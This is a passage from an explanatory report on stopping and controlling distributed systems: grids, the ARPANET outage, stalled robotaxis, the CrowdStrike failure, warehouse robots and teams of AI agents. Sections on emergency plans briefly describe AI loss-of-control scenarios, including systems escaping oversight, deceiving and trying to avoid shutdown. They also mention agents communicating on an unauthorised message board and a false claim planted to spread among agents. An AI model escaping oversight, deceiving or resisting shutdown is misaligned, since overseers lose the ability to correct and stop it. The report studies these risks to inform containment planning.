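for every pair of different states. The starting point then stops mattering in the long run, and long-run averages exist, so a long simulation can estimate them. This also allows a check for fairness, for example whether a virtual power plant interrupts similar homes equally often over the years.

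Suppose two copies of a charging network differ by 100 MW. The agents' responses multiply the gap by 0.5 in half the rounds and by 1.3 in the other half. The average factor is 0.9, so the loop contracts, and the average gap falls below 1 MW after 44 rounds. If 1.3 becomes 1.6, the average factor rises to 1.05, and the loop fails the test because this is above 1. The gap still shrinks in a typical run, since one round of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, so failing the test does not prove that a loop is unstable.

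A loop that passes this test can still be dangerous. It may settle into an unacceptable state, as a market would if its agents always returned to the same inflated price. It may also settle too late. With a factor of 0.99, the 100 MW gap would take 459 rounds to fall below 1 MW, or about 38 hours if each round lasts five minutes, and a transformer could fail long before then.

The result also depends on Nazarov and colleagues' assumption that agents communicate with one another only in response to the broadcast signal. Networks of language models that exchange messages violate this assumption. The condition must hold for every pair of states, but a simulation can sample only some pairs and may miss the worst. For large neural networks, the available methods of estimating C either do not scale or have no known error bound.

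Learning is a further difficulty because it changes the response probabilities that the regulator entered in the first step. If the companies disclose their learning rules, the model can include them. The van fleet and the pricing program would then fail, because the gap between two copies grows by 2 per cent a night. The instability would not appear in a model that held the pricing program's current policy fixed.

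Tests with the actual software would avoid some of these modelling errors. Energy Systems Catapult's *AI risks for energy networks*, which draws on interviews and a review of existing research, warns that algorithms with conflicting aims could make energy networks oscillate. It recommends a shared test environment where companies can try out their AI systems together before using them on the grid, but the results would apply only to the versions tested. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators of the most important systems might limit how much and how often agents learn, or control the timing of model updates across companies. These measures would keep test results valid for longer but would also delay useful corrections.

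## Stopping and containing a distributed system

No test will catch every dangerous interaction, so the people responsible for a network also need a way to stop it. Switching off the component that started the trouble may not be enough. On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, became unusable for several hours because of messages from a computer that was already off. Rosen (1981) explains how this happened in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*.

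Each switching computer on the network regularly sent an update on the state of its lines, numbered from 0 to 63 and then from 0 again. The other computers accepted an update and passed it on if it was newer than the last one from the same source. Update n counted as newer than update m if n was larger by up to 32, or smaller by more than 32. Faulty hardware apparently dropped single bits from one number, so the same update circulated as numbers 8, 40 and 44. Under this rule, 40 was newer than 8, 44 was newer than 40, and 8 was newer than 44. The computers kept forwarding all three and had little capacity left for other work.

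Engineers restarted several computers, which worked until they reconnected and received the bad updates from their neighbours again. The engineers fixed the problem with a software change that made every computer ignore updates from the faulty one. Distributing such a change normally took minutes, but it could take three or four hours during the outage because the control centre could reach most of the computers only through the failing network. Restarting all the computers at once would also have worked.

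The engineers later planned to change "up to 32" in the rule to "less than 32", which breaks this cycle because 8 and 40 are exactly 32 apart. Rosen also wanted a more general safeguard, in which each computer would detect when one task was using too much of its capacity and switch to a mode that let the control centre restart it. The ARPANET had a single control centre and no AI, so divided ownership and sophisticated software do not explain the difficulty.

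### What a stop requires

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. The usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

Suppose a faulty software update makes 1.5 million car chargers switch on and off together. Several companies sold the chargers in several countries, and each charger draws 2 kW when it is on. Someone has to complete six tasks to stop the swings:

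| Task | What it means for the chargers | How divided ownership gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the whole is at fault | Trace the swings in demand to the chargers | Each company's records show chargers that follow their software correctly |
| Locate the active parts | List every charger with the update | No company has the full list |
| Reach them | Send each charger a command to stop | Some are offline, and the rest depend on different companies' servers |
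| Have authority over each | Obtain the companies' consent or order them to act | The grid operator who measures the swings may have no right to command the chargers |
| Stop them in a safe order | Spread the stop over time and across regions | Each company may switch off all its own chargers at once |
| Prevent a restart | Withdraw the update and block automatic restarts | One supplier's server may install the update again |

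These tasks can overlap. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Relays on overloaded lines already do this, although the earlier cascades showed how they can spread a fault. The active parts can also be harder to find than expected. The OpenAI agents that met on an unauthorised message board used a link that would not have appeared on a map of their intended connections.

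Every additional owner makes a complete stop less likely. If five companies each have an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping their chargers within ten minutes, the chance that all five succeed is 77 per cent. With twenty companies, it is 36 per cent.

How thorough a stop must be depends on the process. If twenty companies have equal shares of the chargers and one fails to act, the swings still shrink from 3,000 to 150 MW, which a large grid can absorb. An error that spreads between AI agents needs a much more thorough stop. With the values Xie and colleagues fitted for decentralised groups, and three incoming links per agent, an operator would have to switch off about 98 per cent of the agents at random before the error stopped growing among the rest. Cutting the links between agents, or helping them to recognise the error, could achieve the same result with fewer shutdowns.

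### Harm from a sudden stop

If all 1.5 million chargers are running and stop in the same second, 3,000 MW of demand disappears. This equals continental Europe's *reference incident*, the largest sudden imbalance that its grid operators have traditionally sized their fastest reserves to cover. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), from the Italian energy regulator ARERA, gives the figure as 3,000 MW in either direction, so it covers a loss of demand as well as generation. About 273,000 chargers drawing 11 kW each would be enough to cause a loss of this size.

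The same document describes a newer method, in which operators start with a reserve of 3,000 MW and simulate at least 200 years of random disturbances. They add 100 MW at a time until critical frequency conditions arise no more than once in 20 years on average. An amendment to Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) added this method to the grid operators' agreement in December 2025, so the reserve can now exceed 3,000 MW.

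Losing the chargers would not necessarily cause a blackout. More than 3,000 MW of data-centre demand left the American grid in July 2026, and PJM recovered within minutes. ENTSO-E (2022) tested Europe's emergency plan in simulations with imbalances of up to 10 per cent of total demand, or 44,000 MW. But losing the chargers could use up most or all of the fast reserve and leave the grid exposed to the next fault. This reserve is fully deployed when the frequency is 0.2 hertz from normal, so the surplus could push the frequency towards 50.2 hertz, the threshold at which Germany's older solar inverters used to disconnect.

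Spreading the stop evenly over ten minutes would reduce the change to 5 MW per second, but some chargers would keep switching during that time. If the chargers allow it, a better sequence is to freeze each one in its current state, which ends the swings without a sudden loss of demand, and then turn off the running ones a few at a time. Designers have to build in the freeze command in advance.

Bringing the chargers back needs similar care to limit the rebound. An operator could release 50,000 chargers a minute, which would add 100 MW a minute and take half an hour. Each group should include chargers from many districts, because releasing one whole town at a time could overload that town's transformers, even though load on the national grid would rise just as gradually.

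### Islands and the restart of a dead grid

Grid operators can contain some faults by dividing the network into *islands*, each of which balances its own supply and demand. Suppose region A generates 10,000 MW and uses 8,000 MW, while region B generates 6,000 MW and uses 8,000 MW, so the line between them carries 2,000 MW from A to B. Disconnecting this line keeps a fault in B from reaching A, but A must immediately cut its generation by a fifth, and B must disconnect a quarter of its demand. A split does less harm where little power crosses the boundary, and the best boundary changes from hour to hour.

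Where a power grid splits often depends on which protective relays trip, as it did in Europe in November 2006. In April 2025 the lines between Spain and France disconnected too late to prevent a blackout in Spain and Portugal, but nearly all the rest of continental Europe kept its power supply.

Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls. The European Union (2017) network code on electricity emergency and restoration requires operators to prepare two methods. If a neighbouring grid is still working, they can bring power in from it. Otherwise they have to build up the grid from stations that can start on their own:

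1. A station with its own starting supply, such as a battery or a diesel generator, energises a line.
2. Operators use this power to start other stations and connect demand in small blocks, which forms an island.
3. In each island, one operator becomes the *frequency leader* and directs the use of reserves. The others first suspend their own manual use of them, so that two operators do not correct the same shortage twice.
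4. When two islands are stable, another appointed leader matches their frequency, voltage and timing and then connects them.

Timing matters in the last step because the alternating current on both sides has to rise and fall together. If one island runs at 50.0 hertz and the other at 50.1, they drift out of alignment and back every ten seconds. Connecting them at the wrong moment can damage equipment by sending a surge of current through the line.

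Rebound makes it harder to reconnect demand. If heat pumps normally run 40 per cent of the time, a block of homes whose pumps usually draw 10 MW could draw 25 MW after a long power cut, when all the pumps run at once. Operators then have to reconnect smaller blocks or keep some of the pumps off. By contrast, engineers could not fix the ARPANET by restarting a few computers at a time, because those still running passed the bad updates back.

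### What a device should do when it loses contact

A stop command cannot reach a device that is offline, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will behave. Energy Systems Catapult's *What happens to a digitalised grid if the internet breaks down?* describes a cold winter evening on which the local network is full. The network company is holding back car charging and using stored heat to limit the demand from heat pumps. It does this through a controller in each home, and then the connection fails. The controller could respond in several ways:

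| Response | Benefit | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without a limit | Customers notice no change at first | Chargers and heat pumps overload the network |
| Disconnect the home | The local network cannot overload | Customers lose power unnecessarily |
| Follow a stored limit | The home keeps some power | A low limit wastes capacity, and a high one allows overloads |
| Estimate the limit from local conditions | The home can use more of the spare capacity | The estimate may be wrong |

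Like the equal caps on each home's peak, a stored limit has to be very low to rule out an overload.

The last option uses the voltage at the home. While the connection works, the controller records the voltage each time an instruction arrives and learns which voltages usually come with which instructions. When the connection fails, it measures the voltage and does what the network company would probably have asked. Energy Systems Catapult suggests making these estimates cautious, and presents the idea as a way to explore the problem rather than as a finished design.

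The estimates could still fail in a way that a test in one home would miss. If every controller measures a healthy voltage and starts charging at the same time, the voltage will drop and they may all stop again. Random delays and small steps would reduce this risk. The recorded instructions are also useful only if they were correct. If an attacker has been sending false instructions for weeks, the controllers will have learned from them.

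Engineers can also design devices to run only while they hold a valid permit. A charger's permit might expire after 15 minutes unless the company's server renews it. The company can then stop even an offline charger by letting its permit expire, and it can restrict an AI agent in the same way with access keys that expire. But if the server fails, every device that depends on it also stops. If the permits of 1.5 million chargers expired together, the grid would lose 3,000 MW. Staggering the expiry times would spread the loss over 15 minutes.

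### Stalled robotaxis

Stopping is often the safest choice for a single automated car that cannot decide what to do, but many cars stopping at once can block traffic. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, during a power cut that affected up to 130,000 customers. Waymo's robotaxis stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted a resident who found five of them crowding one junction, where an Uber driver had to swerve between them.

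Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars that need help. They keep up with 18 a minute, but at 24 the queue grows by four cars every minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 minutes. Each waiting car also obstructs others, which may then need help too.

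The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Smith suggested several possible causes of the jam, including failed wireless communications, cars that rejected the advice they received, and a poorly managed queue for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo's later account is most consistent with an overloaded queue.

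Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a staged stop, which Waymo could order without any other owner's permission. It also began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had introduced as a precaution.

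One of three comparable events in 2026 occurred on 31 March, when more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police and says that some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear nine days later, so the event may have been a fault rather than a deliberate safety stop.

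On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. A car with an empty battery cannot move on command, so an operator who waits too long to withdraw a fleet may no longer be able to.

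Waymo acted earlier for the floods of 18 November than it had for the fireworks traffic. It tracked the storm, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes two stranded cars, one of which blocked a flooded junction. Acting early left fewer cars on the road to get stuck, but floods and fireworks traffic are too different for the comparison to prove that early withdrawal works better.

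Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. Smith recommends that companies and local officials plan together for lost communications and for more stranded cars than recovery crews can handle. Smith also wants a minimum standard for the stopped state an automated car falls back on, and argues that a car may belong in a lower category of automation if it pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not.

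### Legal power to order a stop

European electricity law gives grid operators powers that cut across ownership. Under the European Union code, each transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage grid, must prepare an emergency plan in consultation with local network companies and certain large or important users, known as *significant grid users*. Its main powers to limit or disconnect are as follows:

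| What the transmission operator may do | When it may do so |
|---|---|
| Set the power level that a significant grid user must hold | To correct frequency or power flows, within the user's technical limits |
| Disconnect a significant grid user | To correct frequency or power flows |
| Require local network companies to disconnect a stated amount of demand | To relieve overloads, low voltage or a shortage of power |
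| Disconnect a line to another country | After coordination with neighbouring operators, or alone in exceptional cases to protect people or equipment |

Significant grid users and local network companies must carry out operators' instructions without undue delay. A significant grid user that has been disconnected must stay off until the operator allows it to reconnect, which also guards against unwanted restarts. Operators may use only the measures they need, and they must report to the regulator within 30 days of disconnecting users or demand. The plan also identifies high-priority users and sets the terms for disconnecting them.

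These powers work through the electricity supply. An operator could cut off a district full of faulty chargers, but the charger companies would still have to remove the faulty update. Cutting the power to a data centre might not stop its software, because the centre could run on its own batteries and generators, as data centres in Virginia did. These powers also don't determine who could stop a group of AI agents that belong to companies in several countries.

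Sienicki and Sienicki argue that distribution alone does not make a network uncontrollable. People can still intervene effectively if they have divided the network into parts they can isolate, agreed in advance who may authorise a stop, and set up monitoring and shutdown procedures. They then need to check whether harmful activity could continue after individual components are off.

The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but the cases above support this part of it. The European grid has many owners and a legal chain of command for emergencies. The ARPANET and Waymo's fleet each had a single operator, who still struggled when the usual means of control became overloaded or depended on the failing network. The number of owners is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether anyone can stop a network.

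However, a power grid may be easier to contain than a network of AI agents. A grid operator can open a switch to cut off devices whether or not they respond to commands, and a charger cannot move to another grid. But someone can copy an AI agent to another company's computers, where it may run under different laws. Most recorded grid failures also involved simple automatic devices rather than AI, so experience with stopping those devices is of little use for stopping agents that react to the attempt.

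Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that dependence can weaken control even when authority is clear. A hospital or bank may have the authority to switch off a system but no other way to do its work. Backup systems make a shutdown easier to accept, provided they do not share the fault. Extra copies of the harmful process make a shutdown harder, because operators have to find and stop each one.

### Emergency plans for loss of control of AI

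AI developers and governments agree less about when an emergency begins than Europe's grid operators do, who agree on frequency limits to within a fraction of a hertz. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments, developers and others had no common framework for analysing such incidents. Developers' safety frameworks also took inconsistent approaches to escalation, with no clear threshold for an emergency response.

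Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. Developers should prepare rapid containment measures, write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and improve coordination across sectors and borders.

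These recommendations address most of the six tasks, but they start from an autonomous, general-purpose AI that escapes human oversight. A harmful loop among many limited agents, each under its owner's supervision, might not meet that definition. If the definition determines who receives a warning and who responds, an emergency plan may need a second trigger based on the state of the whole network, such as rapid price swings or a sudden rise in message traffic.

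Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale of warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 0 is normal operation, and level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments, and level 4 widespread incidents and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. Their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, also ran two tabletop exercises in which participants worked through an imagined loss-of-control incident. The exercises revealed gaps in people's knowledge of the possible consequences.

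A common scale could help companies and governments decide sooner when to act. But the seven warning signs it is based on, such as deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, mostly concern the behaviour of individual AI systems. Agents that place orders and amplify one another's mistakes, or chargers that respond to the same price, might cause harm without first showing any of these signs.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also describe an American bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which lists loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy may need to evaluate. The bill's definition of loss of control is broader than RAND's and includes AI systems that operate beyond their intended scope or behave unpredictably in ways that harm humanity. Evaluating such an incident would help with detection, but stopping it would also require authority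 over the companies whose systems are involved.

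## Central, layered and distributed control compared

A central controller would avoid many of the difficulties described so far, because it would have every measurement and would not need to persuade other owners. If measurements arrived instantly, calculation took no time and the controller never failed, it could never do worse than separate controllers, because it could always make the same decisions as they do. The claim that distributed systems are harder to control depends on this argument. Experiments that give the same task to differently arranged controllers show how much these conditions matter.

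Separate controllers are not always at a disadvantage. Their best rules can be easy to find if messages travel faster than physical effects. Companies in a supply chain can also reduce order swings by sharing demand data, without a central planner.

### Two simulated energy networks

In the neighbourhood that Frost and Nieße simulated, central and local controllers both recovered from the same falsified power values, using alerts from the same observers. Neither changed how long the agents took to reach a solution, so the only measured difference was the extra message traffic when neighbours passed on warnings. (Frost and Nieße call that arrangement decentralised, but its controllers exchange warnings, so it is distributed in the sense defined earlier.)

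Detecting the attack was harder than responding to it. In earlier tests, Frost and Nieße found that no observer could reliably detect the false values without access to the messages' content. With that access, observers that each monitored one component did better than a central observer with data from the whole network. A central controller may therefore need local observers, especially where privacy rules keep household data out of a central database. Frost and Nieße also describe a layered controller, in which local controllers warn their neighbours and a central one then reconfigures the network, but they did not test it.

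Hines and Talukdar (2007), in *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*, tested a distributed defence against cascades of overloaded lines. They placed a software agent at each of the 118 nodes of a standard test grid. An agent can reduce only the generation and demand at its own node, but all the agents share the goal of clearing every overload at the lowest cost before relays disconnect the lines. An agent that detects an overload takes four steps:

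1. It calculates a plan for itself and the other agents, using a model of the grid that is detailed nearby and crude further away.
2. It compares this plan with those of the agents that would have to act.
3. If the plans differ widely, the agents exchange measurements and recalculate, up to three times.
4. It carries out its own part of the plan, measures the result and starts again.

Hines and Talukdar ran 771 simulations, each starting with the failure of two lines. They repeated every simulation with agents that acted alone, skipping the second and third steps. The target was to bring the worst overload down to the line's limit in four time steps. In a typical case, where agents received live measurements from up to two lines away, the cooperating agents met the target almost exactly, while the agents acting alone failed to clear the overload in time. Across all the simulations, cooperating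 agents needed about one time step more than planned, however far their measurements reached.

Hines and Talukdar measured the agents' progress against the four-step target, not against the best plan a central controller could have found, so these results do not show how close the agents came to that plan. The agents may have cut more demand than necessary. Comparing the two would have been feasible, since Hines and Talukdar report that standard software quickly finds the best central plan for grids with fewer than 200 nodes.

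They considered real-time central control impossible for the eastern United States grid, which has about 50,000 nodes and 100 control areas. They also objected that separate companies would have to accept one controller, and that its failure would affect the whole grid. Computers have improved a great deal since 2007, but these two objections still apply. Their own scheme also needs cooperation between companies, because an area could avoid power cuts by claiming that its demand is unusually valuable. Its agents need at least a second or so to respond, so they might have had time to act between the first two line failures in Italy in 2003, but not in the last seconds before the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed.

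### Warehouse robots

In warehouses, both local and central planning have a clear weakness. Robots that each follow their own shortest route can block one another, as when robots A and B enter a corridor that is six cells long and one robot wide:

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A → | | | | | ← B |
| 1 | | A → | | | ← B | |
| 2 | | | A → | ← B | | |
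| 3 and later | | | A → | ← B | | |

Neither robot is faulty, but each waits for the other to move. If both back up one cell and try again, they meet again. This kind of deadlock becomes common as traffic grows. Suppose crossing a corridor takes 10 seconds and robots reach the far end at random, once a minute on average. If they enter without checking, the chance that a second robot enters before the first has left is 15 per cent. With four arrivals a minute, it is 49 per cent.

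Letting only one robot into the corridor at a time prevents the deadlock. Making the lower-priority robot reverse also works, unless a third robot has followed it in. PIBT, a method by Keisuke Okumura and colleagues, addresses this by passing priority along the queue. While a robot is making way for another, it inherits that robot's priority, so it can push back the one behind it. On maps where every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop, every robot eventually reaches its destination. A lone corridor between two rooms does not meet this condition, so the guarantee does not apply there.

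A central planner can avoid the deadlock by holding B outside until A has left, but finding the best plan for a whole fleet is very hard. At each step a robot can move in four directions or wait, so ten robots have nearly ten million combinations of moves, and a hundred robots have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The planner can discard most of these, but Jingjin Yu and Steven LaValle proved in 2013 that finding the fastest or shortest joint plan is NP-hard. Finding any plan that works is much easier. Large warehouses therefore use planners that find good routes rather than the best ones.

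Hang Ma and colleagues compared central and distributed planning in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding for Online Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (2017). In one of their distributed methods, robots take turns holding a shared list of all planned routes. The robot with the list chooses a delivery and adds a route that avoids the others. On the same simulated deliveries, a central planner generally finished sooner, but the shared-list method needed far less computing time and remained practical with hundreds of robots. Unlike the central planner, it was also guaranteed to finish every delivery if the warehouse had enough parking places and no parked robot could block the only route.

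Later planners handle much larger fleets by preventing collisions only a short way ahead. In *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (2021), Jiaoyang Li and colleagues did this for the next few steps and then planned again. Their method worked with 1,000 simulated robots, which filled 38.9 per cent of the empty cells.

In *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (2024), He Jiang and colleagues tested a control system with up to 10,000 robots. Each robot used a neural network to choose its next move from local information and messages from its neighbours. A separate step removed collisions, and guidance computed for the whole map steered the robots away from congestion. Across six maps, the robots completed 16 per cent more tasks in the same time than with the best conventional search method. Because the design combines local and central control, this result does not show that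 local control is better.

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had more than a million robots at over 300 sites, and that a new AI model for coordinating them would cut their travel time by 10 per cent. Robots in different buildings form separate fleets, since they cannot block one another. Amazon gave no figures for deadlocks.

In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots with different abilities use language models to plan for themselves, and they coordinate as a team from time to time. They performed better overall than robots under a central language-model planner, which had to work from a compressed summary of the whole task. In one run, the central planner misjudged how much of the work was complete, and all the robots stood idle while an object was still missing.

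### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the largest controlled comparison of AI teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The researchers kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so a team had to share the budget that a single agent could spend alone. In *independent* teams, agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In centralised teams, an *orchestrator* assigns the work, checks it and combines the results. In teams that the paper calls decentralised and control engineers would call distributed, agents debate until they agree.

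| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Over these five tasks, the average success rate was 47 per cent for centralised teams, 49 per cent for distributed teams and 48 per cent for single agents. Results varied widely between tasks. Central coordination raised success on financial analysis by four-fifths but halved it on planning. On a sixth task, working at a computer's command line, it lowered success from 34 to 28 per cent. This last result is less reliable because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 command-line problems.

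Part of the reason for the contrast can be seen in the agents' logs. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget. In financial analysis, however, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately and then combine their findings.

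Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, describe this limit with Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers that share work. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, s workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 when p is 0.9, 1.7 when it is 0.5 and only 1.2 when it is 0.2. In coding tests with up to five agents, the gains followed the same order. The law concerns speed, but under a fixed budget an agent that adds little to the work still uses up resources, which can reduce accuracy too.

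Mieczkowski and colleagues also expect each structure to have its own weakness. If a central agent assigns all the work in advance, one slow agent holds up the team. If agents choose their own work, they exchange more messages and may overwrite one another's files.

#### Error amplification

The best-known figures from Kim and colleagues' experiments are the *error amplification factors*, which, relative to a single agent, were 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for distributed teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary for general readers, presents central checking as a safety feature and describes the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

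The full paper defines the factor differently, as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the agents' logs. The factor cannot mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent failed about half the time and no team could fail much more than twice as often. Counting failed tasks gives a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factor did not significantly predict a team's performance once the researchers accounted for other features of its coordination.

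More specific results still support central checking. Agents left out necessary information in 24.1 per cent of cases in independent teams, compared with 11.2 per cent in distributed teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Logical contradictions followed the same order. A central checker therefore had a modest advantage over a debate between equals. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now at least a year old, and in the paper's tests extra agents helped less when one agent could already do the task well.

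A hub that repeats what it receives without checking it can make matters worse, because it passes errors to every agent by the shortest path. The false claim that Xie and colleagues planted reached every agent in the groups connected through a hub. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator, by contrast, compared its agents' reasoning before combining their work.

#### Splitting the task and limiting the team

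*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 arrangements of the same five agents, all running the same model. At one extreme, a central controller planned the work, assigned it and reviewed the results. At the other, each agent decided whether to answer a question, divide it or pass it on. In the intermediate arrangements, a coordinator split each question into parts and sent some to a centralised group and the rest to a distributed one. An intermediate arrangement scored highest in five of six cases.

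This seems to favour a mixture of central and distributed control, but four of the 15 arrangements suggest another explanation:

| Questions | Centralised, not split | Centralised, split first | Distributed, split first | Distributed, not split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 48.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
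| Graduate-level questions (RBench-T) | 55.8% | 63.3% | 69.8% | 55.4% |
| Further reasoning questions (SMFR) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 4.2% |

The two middle columns contain almost no mixing, since nearly all the parts went to one group. Yet splitting the question often changed the score more than switching between centralised and distributed control. Once the coordinator split the questions, distributed control did better on three sets and centralised control on two. Peng and colleagues caution that their results do not show that mixing caused the gains. There were also 13 intermediate arrangements and only two extremes, so the intermediate ones had more chances to score highly by luck.

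Team size also affects performance. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up programs and writing formal proofs. The agents in a team shared a message forum and had no manager. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. Growing a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four.

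Small teams gain from both cooperation and repeated attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts has an expected score of

μ + σa

where a is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten had 79.0 and 8.5. The formula gives about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it gains nothing from selection.

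On three tasks, teams of ten agents with a manager assigning the work scored lower than both teams without a manager and agents working alone, because the managed agents had to wait for instructions. Kim and colleagues' results for financial analysis show that a manager does not always lower performance. Wang and colleagues' method also requires a program that can score every attempt and discard the bad ones, but a grid operator cannot repeat the same evening ten times and keep the best result.

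### Failures of central services

Most of these experiments assume that the central controller is working. A controller that works 99.9 per cent of the time is out of action for almost nine hours a year, and whenever it fails, every component loses control at once. With a thousand separate controllers of the same reliability, an average of one would be out of action at any moment, but if their failures were independent, they would practically never all fail together.

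A working central controller can still be too slow or too busy. It has to receive measurements, calculate a response and send out commands, and each step takes longer as the network grows. Waymo's remote staff, a central service of this kind, had a backlog of requests from robotaxis. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI teams, warns that a central orchestrator may limit scaling and become a single point of failure as the number of agents grows. A central controller is also an attractive target, since an attacker who takes it over can command every component without breaking into each one.

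A mistaken command from the centre can do similar damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. According to the company's analysis, the software supplied 20 values for a new detection rule that required 21, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed about 8.5 million computers. These were less than one per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

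Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of those that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, the number of Falcon installations online was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

The affected computers belonged to thousands of organisations and did not depend on one another to run. They failed together because they accepted the same file from the same source, so the thousand independent controllers in the calculation above would have been no safer if they had shared an update service. CrowdStrike had good reason to distribute detection rules quickly, because delay leaves computers exposed to new attacks. After the failure, it began releasing them in stages. Sending the faulty file first to one per cent of those 8.5 million computers and waiting an hour could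 have limited the damage to about 85,000.

### Layers with different speeds

Layered control is meant to combine the speed of local controllers with the wider view of a slower controller above them. If the connection between the layers fails, the local controllers can fall back on stored limits.

Large power grids already work this way. Taft, in *Grid Structure Loops*, describes several nested control loops:

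| Task | How often the controller acts |
|---|---|
| Adjust each generator's output locally | Continuously |
| Correct the grid's frequency | Every 4 or 6 seconds |
| Rebalance supply and demand | Every 5 or 15 minutes |
| Schedule generation | From hourly to a day ahead |

The difference in speed helps keep the loops from interfering with each other. A controller that acts every five minutes can measure the result after the faster loops have settled. If it acted every few seconds, it would often respond to a change that a generator was already correcting, and the two corrections together would be too large.

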